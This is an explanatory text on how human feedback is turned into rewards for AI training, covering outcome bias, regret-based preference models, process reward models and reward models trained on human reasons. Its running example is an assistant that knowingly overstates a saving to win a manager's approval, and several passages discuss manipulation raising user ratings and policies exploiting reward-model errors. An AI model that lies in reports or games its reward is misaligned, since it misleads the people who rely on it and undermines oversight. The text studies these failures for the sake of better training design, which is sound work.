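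Hindsight can also come from other sources. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses a language model to predict the wider social consequences of a response, and uses the prediction as feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. If adding that message to the model's input would have made it less likely to write a particular word, the method treats that word as a probable mistake.

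### Too much attention to results

In the shopping task, the result exposed false claims but didn't show whether the chatbot had lied or misread the list. This kind of hindsight still can't separate B from C. In the purchase example, it could even make the labels worse, because a manager who learns that the purchase turned out well has a new reason to approve of a false report. Baron and Hershey's students similarly judged a risky operation more favorably when the patient lived.

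Consequences therefore give judges evidence they need about the agent's conduct, but they also reflect luck, which can distort the judges' view of the decision. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*) tested several ways to reduce this distortion.

In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She spends money meant for flood protection on new kitchens. Either the river stays low or a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. In a second story, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection, and either meets nobody or injures another driver. The table shows how much the outcome affected people's judgements, measured as Cohen's d.

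| What participants did | Blame, flood | Punishment, flood | Blame, car | Punishment, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one story with its result | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Read both versions side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the result | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
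| Read an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories, they found that side-by-side reading, the alternative ending and the expert's estimate all significantly reduced the effect on blame and punishment. None removed the effect on punishment, which seems to depend on results even when people think carefully. The expert in the flood story put the risk at 5%, but more than half of the participants then gave a higher figure.

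Estimating the risk in advance didn't significantly reduce the outcome's effect on blame. This is weak evidence against asking for judgements before the result is known, because participants still rated blame after they knew what had happened. If they had rated blame beforehand, the result couldn't have influenced their ratings.

Developers could adapt the alternative endings by showing judges several simulated consequences of the same advice, some good and some bad. Judges would then get a sense of the risk without focusing on one result. This is an inference from the flood and car stories, and Liang and colleagues didn't test it.

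### Formats that isolate intention

A matched pair with equal outcomes is the most direct way to measure how much judges care about intention. For B and C, the record would show that one assistant misread the figure and the other knew it, while the report and the result would be the same. If judges consistently prefer B, the result can't be the reason. Pairs with the same intention and different results would measure the effect of the outcome.

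The purpose of such pairs, like that of Kneer and Machery's paired stories, is easy to guess, so judges may give intention more weight than usual.

Developers could also ask for one rating before revealing the result and another afterwards. The difference estimates the outcome effect, as long as the result reveals nothing new about the agent's conduct. The shoppers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback lowered their ratings by about 1.1 points, but they had learned of false claims as well as bad purchases, so the drop can't be attributed to luck alone. It would be better to first reveal what the assistant knew, then ask for a rating, and only then reveal whether the purchase turned out well.

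A single rating also forces judges to combine everything they care about. With separate ratings for the result, the conduct and the intention, B might score well on the result and the intention but badly on conduct, while C would score well only on the result. Developers could then decide openly how much each rating should count. Asking about intention before revealing the result would be safer because of the Knobe effect.

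These three formats are inferences from psychology and experimental economics. Liang, Christiano, Ouyang and their colleagues collected comparisons to train AI systems, but none used these formats to separate intention from outcome. Systems have been trained with hindsight feedback and then tested, though mostly with simulated judges. The correction for judges' beliefs has worked only in toy problems.

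In experiments by Kneer and Machery and by Kneer and Skoczeń, luck had less effect on people's judgements when they saw the lucky and the unlucky agent together. Most preference data come from judges who see two responses together, so ordinary pairwise comparison may already shift some weight from luck to intention.

But the people in those experiments read two stories that were identical except for the ending, which made the role of luck obvious, whereas two ordinary responses differ in many ways. The participants also rated each agent on a scale, so they could rate both the same, but labellers often have to choose one response over the other.

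Forcing people to choose could bring the outcome effect back. In the car story, 86% of participants blamed the lucky and unlucky drivers equally. Suppose the other 14% all blamed the unlucky driver more. If equal ratings count as ties, a Bradley–Terry model puts the lucky driver about 0.3 points ahead. If everyone has to choose, and three quarters of those who see no difference pick the lucky driver, the gap grows to about 1.3 points.

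## Preference models that score decisions instead of results

To turn judges' choices into rewards, developers have to assume what the judges compared. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, another doesn't buy one, and 62% of judges prefer the second person's behaviour. If the judges compared results, the Bradley–Terry formula gives winning a reward about half a point lower than keeping the money. If they compared decisions, they may like winning as much as anyone but think the ticket was a bad buy. The same choices therefore lead to different rewards, even though the formula is the same in both cases.

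### Partial return and regret

Most reward learning from trajectories, including Christiano and colleagues' method, assumes that judges compare partial returns, meaning the sums of the rewards collected within each clip. For clips A and B:

partial return(A) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(partial return(A) − partial return(B))

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and sₜ₊₁ is the next situation. The formula leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. If only the final result of a chess game earns a reward, two clips from the middle of the game both have a partial return of 0, even if one contains a blunder.

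Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that judges compare regret instead. Regret is defined with two quantities:

- V*(s) is the total future reward an agent can expect from situation s if it makes the best possible choices from then on.
- Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then makes the best possible choices.

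V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is therefore how much the agent gives up, on average, by taking action a. Adding this up over a clip gives:

regret(A) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

A clip has zero regret if every action in it is a best choice, and positive regret otherwise.

If nothing in the environment depends on chance, most of the terms cancel:

regret(A) = V*(start) − [partial return(A) + V*(end)]

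Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in safety and ends just before a serious crash. In the second, it starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape scores −1 and a crash −100. The first clip scores higher on partial return, with 0 against −1, because the crash hasn't happened yet. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second clip's is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible.

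The two models can make different predictions if the clips start in different situations, stop before the end of the episode or involve chance. Otherwise, their predictions are identical.

### Taking the luck out of a lottery ticket

Suppose a ticket costs 1 point and has a 10% chance of paying 5. The ticket pays 0.5 points on average, so Q*(buy) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The best choice is not to buy, so V* = 0. The regret of buying is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, whether the ticket wins or loses.

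| Episode | Partial return | Regret | Preferred to not buying, if judges use partial return | Preferred to not buying, if judges use regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a ticket and won | 4 | 0.5 | 98% | 38% |
| Bought a ticket and lost | −1 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |

The shorter formula for regret doesn't work here, because it assumes there is no chance involved. It would give the winner a regret of 0 − 4 = −4, as if buying had been better than the best possible choice, and the loser a regret of 1. To correct this, Knox and colleagues add the luck at each step, which is the difference between what followed and what the agent could expect:

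luck = [r + V*(next situation)] − Q*(s, a)

The winner's luck is 4 − (−0.5) = 4.5, and the loser's is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. Adding these to the uncorrected figures gives −4 + 4.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In general, the reward and the value of the next situation cancel, leaving V*(s) − Q*(s, a), so the result of the draw has no effect.

Baron and Hershey's bypass experiment showed that people don't judge decisions entirely separately from their results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. They think the uncorrected version, which takes the future into account but doesn't remove the effect of luck, might better fit judges who respond to outcomes.

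### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether developers could recover the judges' reward function from their comparisons. They assumed unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips of a given length, made by judges who follow the preference model exactly. The model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the judges' own.

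The regret model is provably identifiable. A clip has zero regret exactly when it contains only optimal actions, and judges rank such clips highest. A reward function that reproduces the ranking must put the same clips at the top, so it makes the same actions optimal. This holds whether or not the judges' choices are noisy.

Partial return fails this test in three ways.

The first involves risk. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Judges who always pick the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is the better choice only if the prize is 11. If judges sometimes err, their error rate can reveal the size of the prize, because they make fewer errors when the gap between returns is larger. They would prefer safety to a win about once in 8,000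 comparisons if the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11, so developers would need an enormous number of comparisons to detect the difference.

The second problem remains even with noisy judges. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the best policy may change completely. For example, an agent that loses 1 point for each step towards a goal should get there quickly, but adding 2 points to the reward for every step would make it best never to arrive.

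The third problem is that comparing the partial returns of single-step clips gives no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Single-step clips contain no later rewards to discount.

These proofs assume ideal judges. They are a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they aren't evidence that people do.

### The delivery van experiment

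To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues designed a deterministic game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one.

Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons.

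The researchers then measured how well each model predicted these choices from the game's true rewards. The last column converts the average loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to participants' actual choices.

| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
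| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but neither was very accurate. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the figures would probably differ for ordinary pairs.

The model in the last row gives separate weights to the value of the starting situation, the rewards in the clip and the value of the final situation. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Participants therefore gave the van's prospects at the end of the clip almost as much weight as regret does, but gave its starting position only about half as much. They would give a driver who made the best of a bad position less credit than the regret formula would.

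The researchers also hid the true rewards, learned a reward function from the comparisons and computed the best policy for it. Both models led to near-optimal driving with all the data or any tenth of it. The regret model did so more often with about 18 to 90 comparisons.

Partial return needed extra data to do this well. With only the first batch of about 1,400 comparisons, it led to driving worse than random, while regret led to near-optimal driving. The constant-reward problem arose because both clips in a pair in that batch always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the comparisons couldn't show whether an extra move lost or gained points. The researchers then collected comparisons between clips that ended at different times to help the partial return model.

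They also simulated judges in 100 randomly generated versions of the game, and each model learned from judges whose preferences followed that model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving in 83 versions and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the regret model did so in 96 versions and the partial return model in 91.

The human results are good evidence that people judge a clip by more than its rewards. They don't show that people disregard luck, because the game involved none. The corrected and uncorrected versions of regret were therefore identical.

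The regret model is also harder to compute. V* and Q* depend on the reward function, so they change every time the learner updates it. Knox and colleagues found the best policies for many random reward functions in advance. For each new candidate reward function, they then used the most successful of these policies to estimate V* and Q*. This was practical for a small grid and a reward function with six weights. They left larger problems and neural networks to later work.

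### When regret is mistaken for reward

Most systems still assume partial return, so it matters what they learn if people actually judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, showed that they learn an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

An action's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed. In the lottery example, buying a ticket has an advantage of −0.5 and not buying has an advantage of 0. Both preference models add up one number per step in each clip and put the difference between the two sums into the logistic function, so they are fitted the same way. Developers who assume partial return treat those numbers as rewards.

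If the numbers are exact, this does no harm. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by choosing the best action each time. Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, because the agent could take the action with the highest advantage.

In practice the learned values contain errors, and Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on loops, routes that bring the agent back to where it started. Suppose the learned values in the van game are 1.5 points too high for every move. Driving once around a four-move block wastes 4 points, so the true advantages add up to −4, but the learned values add up to 2. A van trained to collect as much of this reward as possible would circle the block forever. It would still drive correctly if it instead took the action with the highest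 learned value at each step, because adding 1.5 to every action doesn't change which one is highest.

The same question arises with chatbots, where judges usually compare single responses. If the score is a reward, it measures only a response's immediate value, and training on it alone ignores later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question may have little value in itself but lead to a much better answer. Knox and colleagues argue that the usual training method fits either interpretation, and that the second avoids assuming that later turns don't matter.

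Hejna and colleagues (2023) use regret-based preferences more directly in a method called contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy without first fitting a reward function. It relies on a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. In that setting, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. Putting this into the regret model gives, in its simplest form:

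P(A preferred to B) = σ(α Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) in A − α Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) in B)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and two one-step clips start in the same situation. If the policy takes the first clip's action 60% of the time and the second clip's action 20% of the time, the formula predicts that 75% of judges will prefer the first clip. Training adjusts these probabilities until the predictions fit the judges' choices. It never has to recalculate V* and Q*, but it produces no separate reward model that developers could test on matched pairs.

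### Changing what people compare

Developers can also try to make judges fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways, mostly with the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use it. This isn't possible in ordinary labelling, because nobody knows the true rewards. In the second, they taught participants to work out one of the two measures, gave them practice with feedback and then asked which clip scored higher on it. They repeated this with a new game about a spaceship, which participants saw only after training on the van game. In the third, they changed only the question they asked participants.

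The table shows how often each model correctly predicted participants' choices. Each comparison group got no special display, training or wording.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return: comparison group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: comparison group | Regret: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
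| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The display and same-game training worked for both measures. In the new game, training in partial return still had a large effect, but training in regret had none. Participants trained in regret rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return, and found it harder to concentrate. But they agreed more strongly that the clip with less regret is better, at 6.6 compared with 4.8 for the equivalent statement about partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively instead of calculating it.

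In the third experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved people's answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because answers to the neutral question were already much closer to regret than to partial return.

The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each comparison as a separate observation, although each person supplied about 50, so the reported significance levels overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment.

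Most of these changes also led to better policies when the researchers learned rewards from the comparisons. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original game. Their answers followed the model closely, but the learned rewards led to poor driving, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems. Getting judges to follow a model more closely doesn't help much if the resulting answers lack the information needed to learn the reward.

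A follow-up added luck to the game through tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Entering one was a good choice far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Asking about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it significantly moved people's preferences towards regret, which ignores where the van happens to come out. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence about how people treat luck, but it suggests that developers should test a question's effect before relying on it.

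Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also propose collecting both kinds of judgement. Comparisons of results would show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and comparisons of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Fitting a reward function to both would use more information than fitting it to either alone.

### Honest mistakes, hidden facts and unfamiliar choices

Regret depends only on the situation, the action and what can be expected to follow. It therefore can't distinguish the honest mistake in purchase B from the lie in purchase C, unless the description of the situation includes what the assistant believed and the reward function depends on that belief. Both reports have more regret than the accurate one in A, provided the reward function rewards accuracy.

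The description also determines what counts as luck. Suppose a doctor can prescribe one of two drugs. The first is worth 10 points to 99% of patients, but the other 1% have an undetectable allergy and lose 100 points. The second is worth 8 points to everyone. If the description leaves out the allergy, the first drug is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points on average, so prescribing it has zero regret, even when the patient has a reaction. If the description includes the allergy, prescribing the first drug to an allergic patient has a regret of 8 − (−100) = 108, although the doctor couldn't have known. To match Baron and Hershey's definition of decision quality, the description would have to include everything the decision-maker could have known, and only that.

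The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise a good choice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when judges lack expertise, and they designed the van game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones weren't. If judges mistake an excellent but unfamiliar move for an error, the learned reward will discourage it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a related model that doesn't assume that judges know how the environment works or that they expect the agent to act optimally after the clip ends.

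Judging by regret also loses some of the ease that Leike and colleagues saw in judging outcomes, because judges need an idea of what the best choice would have been.

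## Labels on steps and on reasons

A judge can often see that a step is wrong without knowing what the best step would have been. Labellers can therefore mark single steps as right or wrong instead of comparing whole trajectories, and these labels are used to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution or action sequence. Labellers can also write down the reasons for their preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use these reasons, but developers can train a reward model to match them as well as the choices.

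### From step labels to a score

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a process reward model for difficult mathematics problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. They stopped at the first negative step. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

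The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label of each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines such a model as a function of the question q and the steps x so far:

pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that step t is correct.

To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them falls to 0.1, the product is 0.08. The product also falls as solutions get longer, since fifty steps at 0.98 give 0.36. Using the lowest step probability instead would avoid this, but the product worked better in their tests.

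The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns these probabilities into a training signal by rewarding each step with log pₜ. The rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of the product of its step probabilities. No reward can be above zero, so a policy trained on these rewards alone would get more reward by writing fewer steps.

Lightman and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of many solutions to a problem, then checked the final answer. They didn't train a policy. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the solutions selected with the process reward model were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, trained only on final answers, and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

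The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions throughout, with their large process reward model replacing human labellers. Labels on steps worked best, followed by the large model's labels on whole solutions. Labels based on checking the final answer worked worst, partly because they mark a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through a mistake.

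### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had already measured how often this happens. They used primary-school problems, such as how many face masks someone needs for two days. One of their models wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

For each of ten models, raters checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers. The table shows six of the models. In its last column, the lower figure counts a solution only if both raters found a mistake, and the higher figure counts it if at least one did.

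| Training, and how the final solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Range across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions; outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
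| Imitation of human solutions; process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model; outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |

The first two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The ranges are wide, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

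The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at avoiding wrong steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier to learn than working out the answer.

They warn against expecting this elsewhere. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other tasks bad conduct can improve the result. Their example is manipulation, which may raise the satisfaction users report. Similarly, an overstated saving can persuade a manager to approve a purchase.

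### Step labels from later success

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods that do this by Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. In the basic version, a language model finishes the solution many times from the same step, and a program checks the answers:

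label for step t = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations from step t

Researchers call these continuations rollouts. If six out of eight rollouts succeed after one step but only one out of eight succeeds after the next, the later step probably contains a mistake.

Averaging over rollouts removes some of the luck in a single result, much as regret does. But the label still depends only on outcomes, because nobody has examined the step. It is therefore high for a faulty step that the model usually recovers from and low for a sound step that the model can't use.

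Suppose success in the purchase example means that the manager approves the purchase and it turns out well. Five of eight simulated continuations succeed after an accurate figure, and seven of eight succeed after an overstated one, because the manager is easier to persuade. The accurate step gets a label of 0.625 and the overstated one 0.875, so a process reward model trained on these labels would score the overstated figure higher. The training would also do little to make the model distinguish the honest mistake in B from the lie in C, since the manager reads the same report in both.

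*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the type of reward model from the type of supervision, and notes that developers can train process reward models without collecting step-level feedback. Even when people rate individual steps, they may be judging the step itself or relying on how things turned out, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

The distinction affects a policy's incentives. Uesato and colleagues argue that if users rate each action on its own merits, an assistant gains nothing by changing what they will want later, because their later ratings don't count towards the earlier action. If the label for an action depends on later satisfaction, the assistant has an incentive to change what users want.

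### Agents that use tools

Much of the work in 2026 concerns agents that browse websites, run code or deal with customers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is harder to tell whether a single action is correct in these tasks than in mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from outcomes. Outcome labels are therefore most common in agent tasks, where Uesato and colleagues would trust them least.

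Rollouts are also harder to run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes them as unreliable for agents and infeasible for long, complex tasks. Running eight rollouts from each of 20 steps adds 160 runs for one episode. Each run has to start from the situation the agent faced at that step, which may be impossible to restore if the agent has since sent an email.

Developers have tried other sources of step scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) mentions Web-Shepherd, which checks web navigation against a list of subgoals, and SWE-PRM, which has proprietary language models score the steps of software agents. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide which attempts get more rollouts, and leaves the outcome reward unchanged.

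*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors in a process reward model. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that operate mobile apps, and rewards them for milestones that a program can verify.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 episodes. Annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the error.

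| Task set | Wrong steps in successful episodes | Correct steps in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA (research with web tools) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL (multi-step tool use) | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 47.3% |

Labelling each step by the result of its episode would have given all of these steps the wrong label. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges and found that the models too often labelled incorrect steps as correct and had difficulty distinguishing harmless exploration from error.

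*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a judge could learn to find wrong steps without step labels. It rewarded language models only for their final verdict on an attempt. On the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, this improved the models' accuracy at finding the first wrong step by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, and the paper attributes this to failures that involve no clearly wrong step, such as a missing action or too little evidence. Dishonesty can also take this form, for example when an assistant never mentions a fee.

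### Correct choices with flawed critiques

Some newer reward models, known as generative reward models, write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers often train them by rewarding any choice that matches a human's choice. With only two options, a model can guess correctly half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with critiques people had written for HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Even when a model chose the right response, its critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a smaller specialised reward model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B. In mathematics, the researchers rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

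In this comparison, "flawed" means that a critique overlapped too little with the human one, so a valid point that the person hadn't made could count against the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the overlap, including for its own critiques. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled themselves, verdicts based on these scores were right 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how they calculated overlap. When they asked Gemini directly whether a critique was correct, it was right 73% of the time.

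The researchers then trained reward models with a bonus for good critiques:

- 0 for a wrong choice
- 1 for a right choice with a flawed critique
- 1 + λ for a right choice with a sufficiently similar critique, where λ is at most 1

Most of the training data had no human critiques, so another model was trained to predict the bonus. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus at all, apparently because the reward criteria then differed between the two parts of the data.

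A small reward model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a modest gain of 1.8 points. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

### Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the choice

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by humans and reward models. They used GPT-5 to split each human explanation into separate reasons, and another language model to match these with a reward model's reasons. Each reason could match only one other, so a single vague remark couldn't count as several matches.

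The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer reasons. In one example, a person preferred one set of advertisements because the other exceeded a length limit and left out the product's name. Both models chose the same set, but o3 found both faults, whereas o3-mini praised the emojis and layout.

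The paper calls a right choice with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", which is misleading because such a choice doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

To train a reward model, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

R = R(reasons) × R(choice)

R(choice) is 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. R(reasons) is higher if the reasons that match the human's come early in the model's list. At each match, the researchers calculate what share of the list so far has matched, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose a person gave four reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match, R(reasons) is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match, R(reasons) is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

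In a controlled comparison, they used the same training procedure and changed only the reward.

| Measure | Reward for the choice only | Reward for reasons × choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average on two benchmarks, 14-billion-parameter model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Average on two benchmarks, 30-billion-parameter model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |
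| Human reasons recovered, creative writing (23.9% before training) | 16.8% | 25.3% |

When training rewarded only the model's choice, its reasons became worse than before training. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero. A language model trained with the better reward model also scored higher on creative writing (69.1% compared with 62.0%).

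When the researchers dropped R(choice) and rewarded only the reasons, nothing rewarded the model for choosing correctly, so it learned to make choices that contradicted its own reasons. Labels on reasons can therefore supplement preference labels but can't replace them.

The two studies aren't fully independent. Both teams worked at Alibaba and trained on human reasons from HelpSteer3, which covers general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Neither study tested whether a reward model could learn to penalize a lie more than a mistake. Human reasons may also be an unreliable record of what drove a preference, if Alicke is right that people often condemn first and find reasons afterwards.

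### Feedback that names an obligation

A judge can also explain what an agent should have done. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns from such explanations. The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated grid world. People may be on the bridge, where the agent could push them off, or may have fallen into the water.

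When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the obligation it violated and the fact that gave rise to that obligation. If the agent ignores a drowning person, for example, the feedback is "rescue" and "there is a person in the water". The agent adds the rule "if there is a person in the water, rescue them" and ranks it above the rules it had been following.

Suppose someone is drowning but another person is blocking the bridge. If the agent holds back to avoid a collision and the judge objects, the agent will put rescue first whenever both facts hold. With only a low score, the agent would have learned that something was wrong, but not which fact mattered.

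The method is fairly blunt, because a single correction settles the ranking for every situation with the same relevant facts, however many people are on the bridge. The agent receives these facts as ready-made labels, and a program acted as the judge in the experiments. The agent makes its moral decisions using rules rather than a reward model. These rules either forbid certain actions or hand control to a policy for the moral task. But developers could collect the same kind of feedback for a reward model. Using it this way would differ from rewarding a policy for its own moral reasoning.

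### Labels for the three purchases

Fan and colleagues' instructions assign −1 both for misinterpreting what a tool returned and for fabricating evidence, so the overstated figure gets the same label in purchase B, where the assistant misread the spreadsheet, and in purchase C, where the assistant lied.

| Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the purchase | Good | Good | Good |
| Step where the assistant writes the figure | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
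| "The report overstates the saving" | False | True | True |
| "The assistant knew the figure was wrong" | False | False | True |
| The assistant's purpose | To inform | To inform | To mislead |

A more detailed log could even make the lie score higher than the honest mistake. If reading the spreadsheet and writing the report are separate steps, B gets −1 for the misreading and −1 for the false figure that follows from it. C gets +1 for reading the spreadsheet correctly and −1 for the false figure. The totals are −2 for B's honest mistake and 0 for C's lie.

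Only a label on knowledge or purpose separates B from C in the way most people would want. These are different facts, since an assistant might knowingly write a false figure without meaning to mislead, as in a draft it has clearly marked as an example. A written reason can supply either fact, but "the report overstates the saving" would be a good reason for marking down both reports without mentioning knowledge or purpose. Developers would have to ask about each directly, perhaps as separate ratings, and labellers would need a record with enough information to answer.

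### Cost and agreement

Step labels take a lot of work to collect. Lightman and colleagues gathered almost 1.1 million to get 800,000 usable ones. Before the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous.

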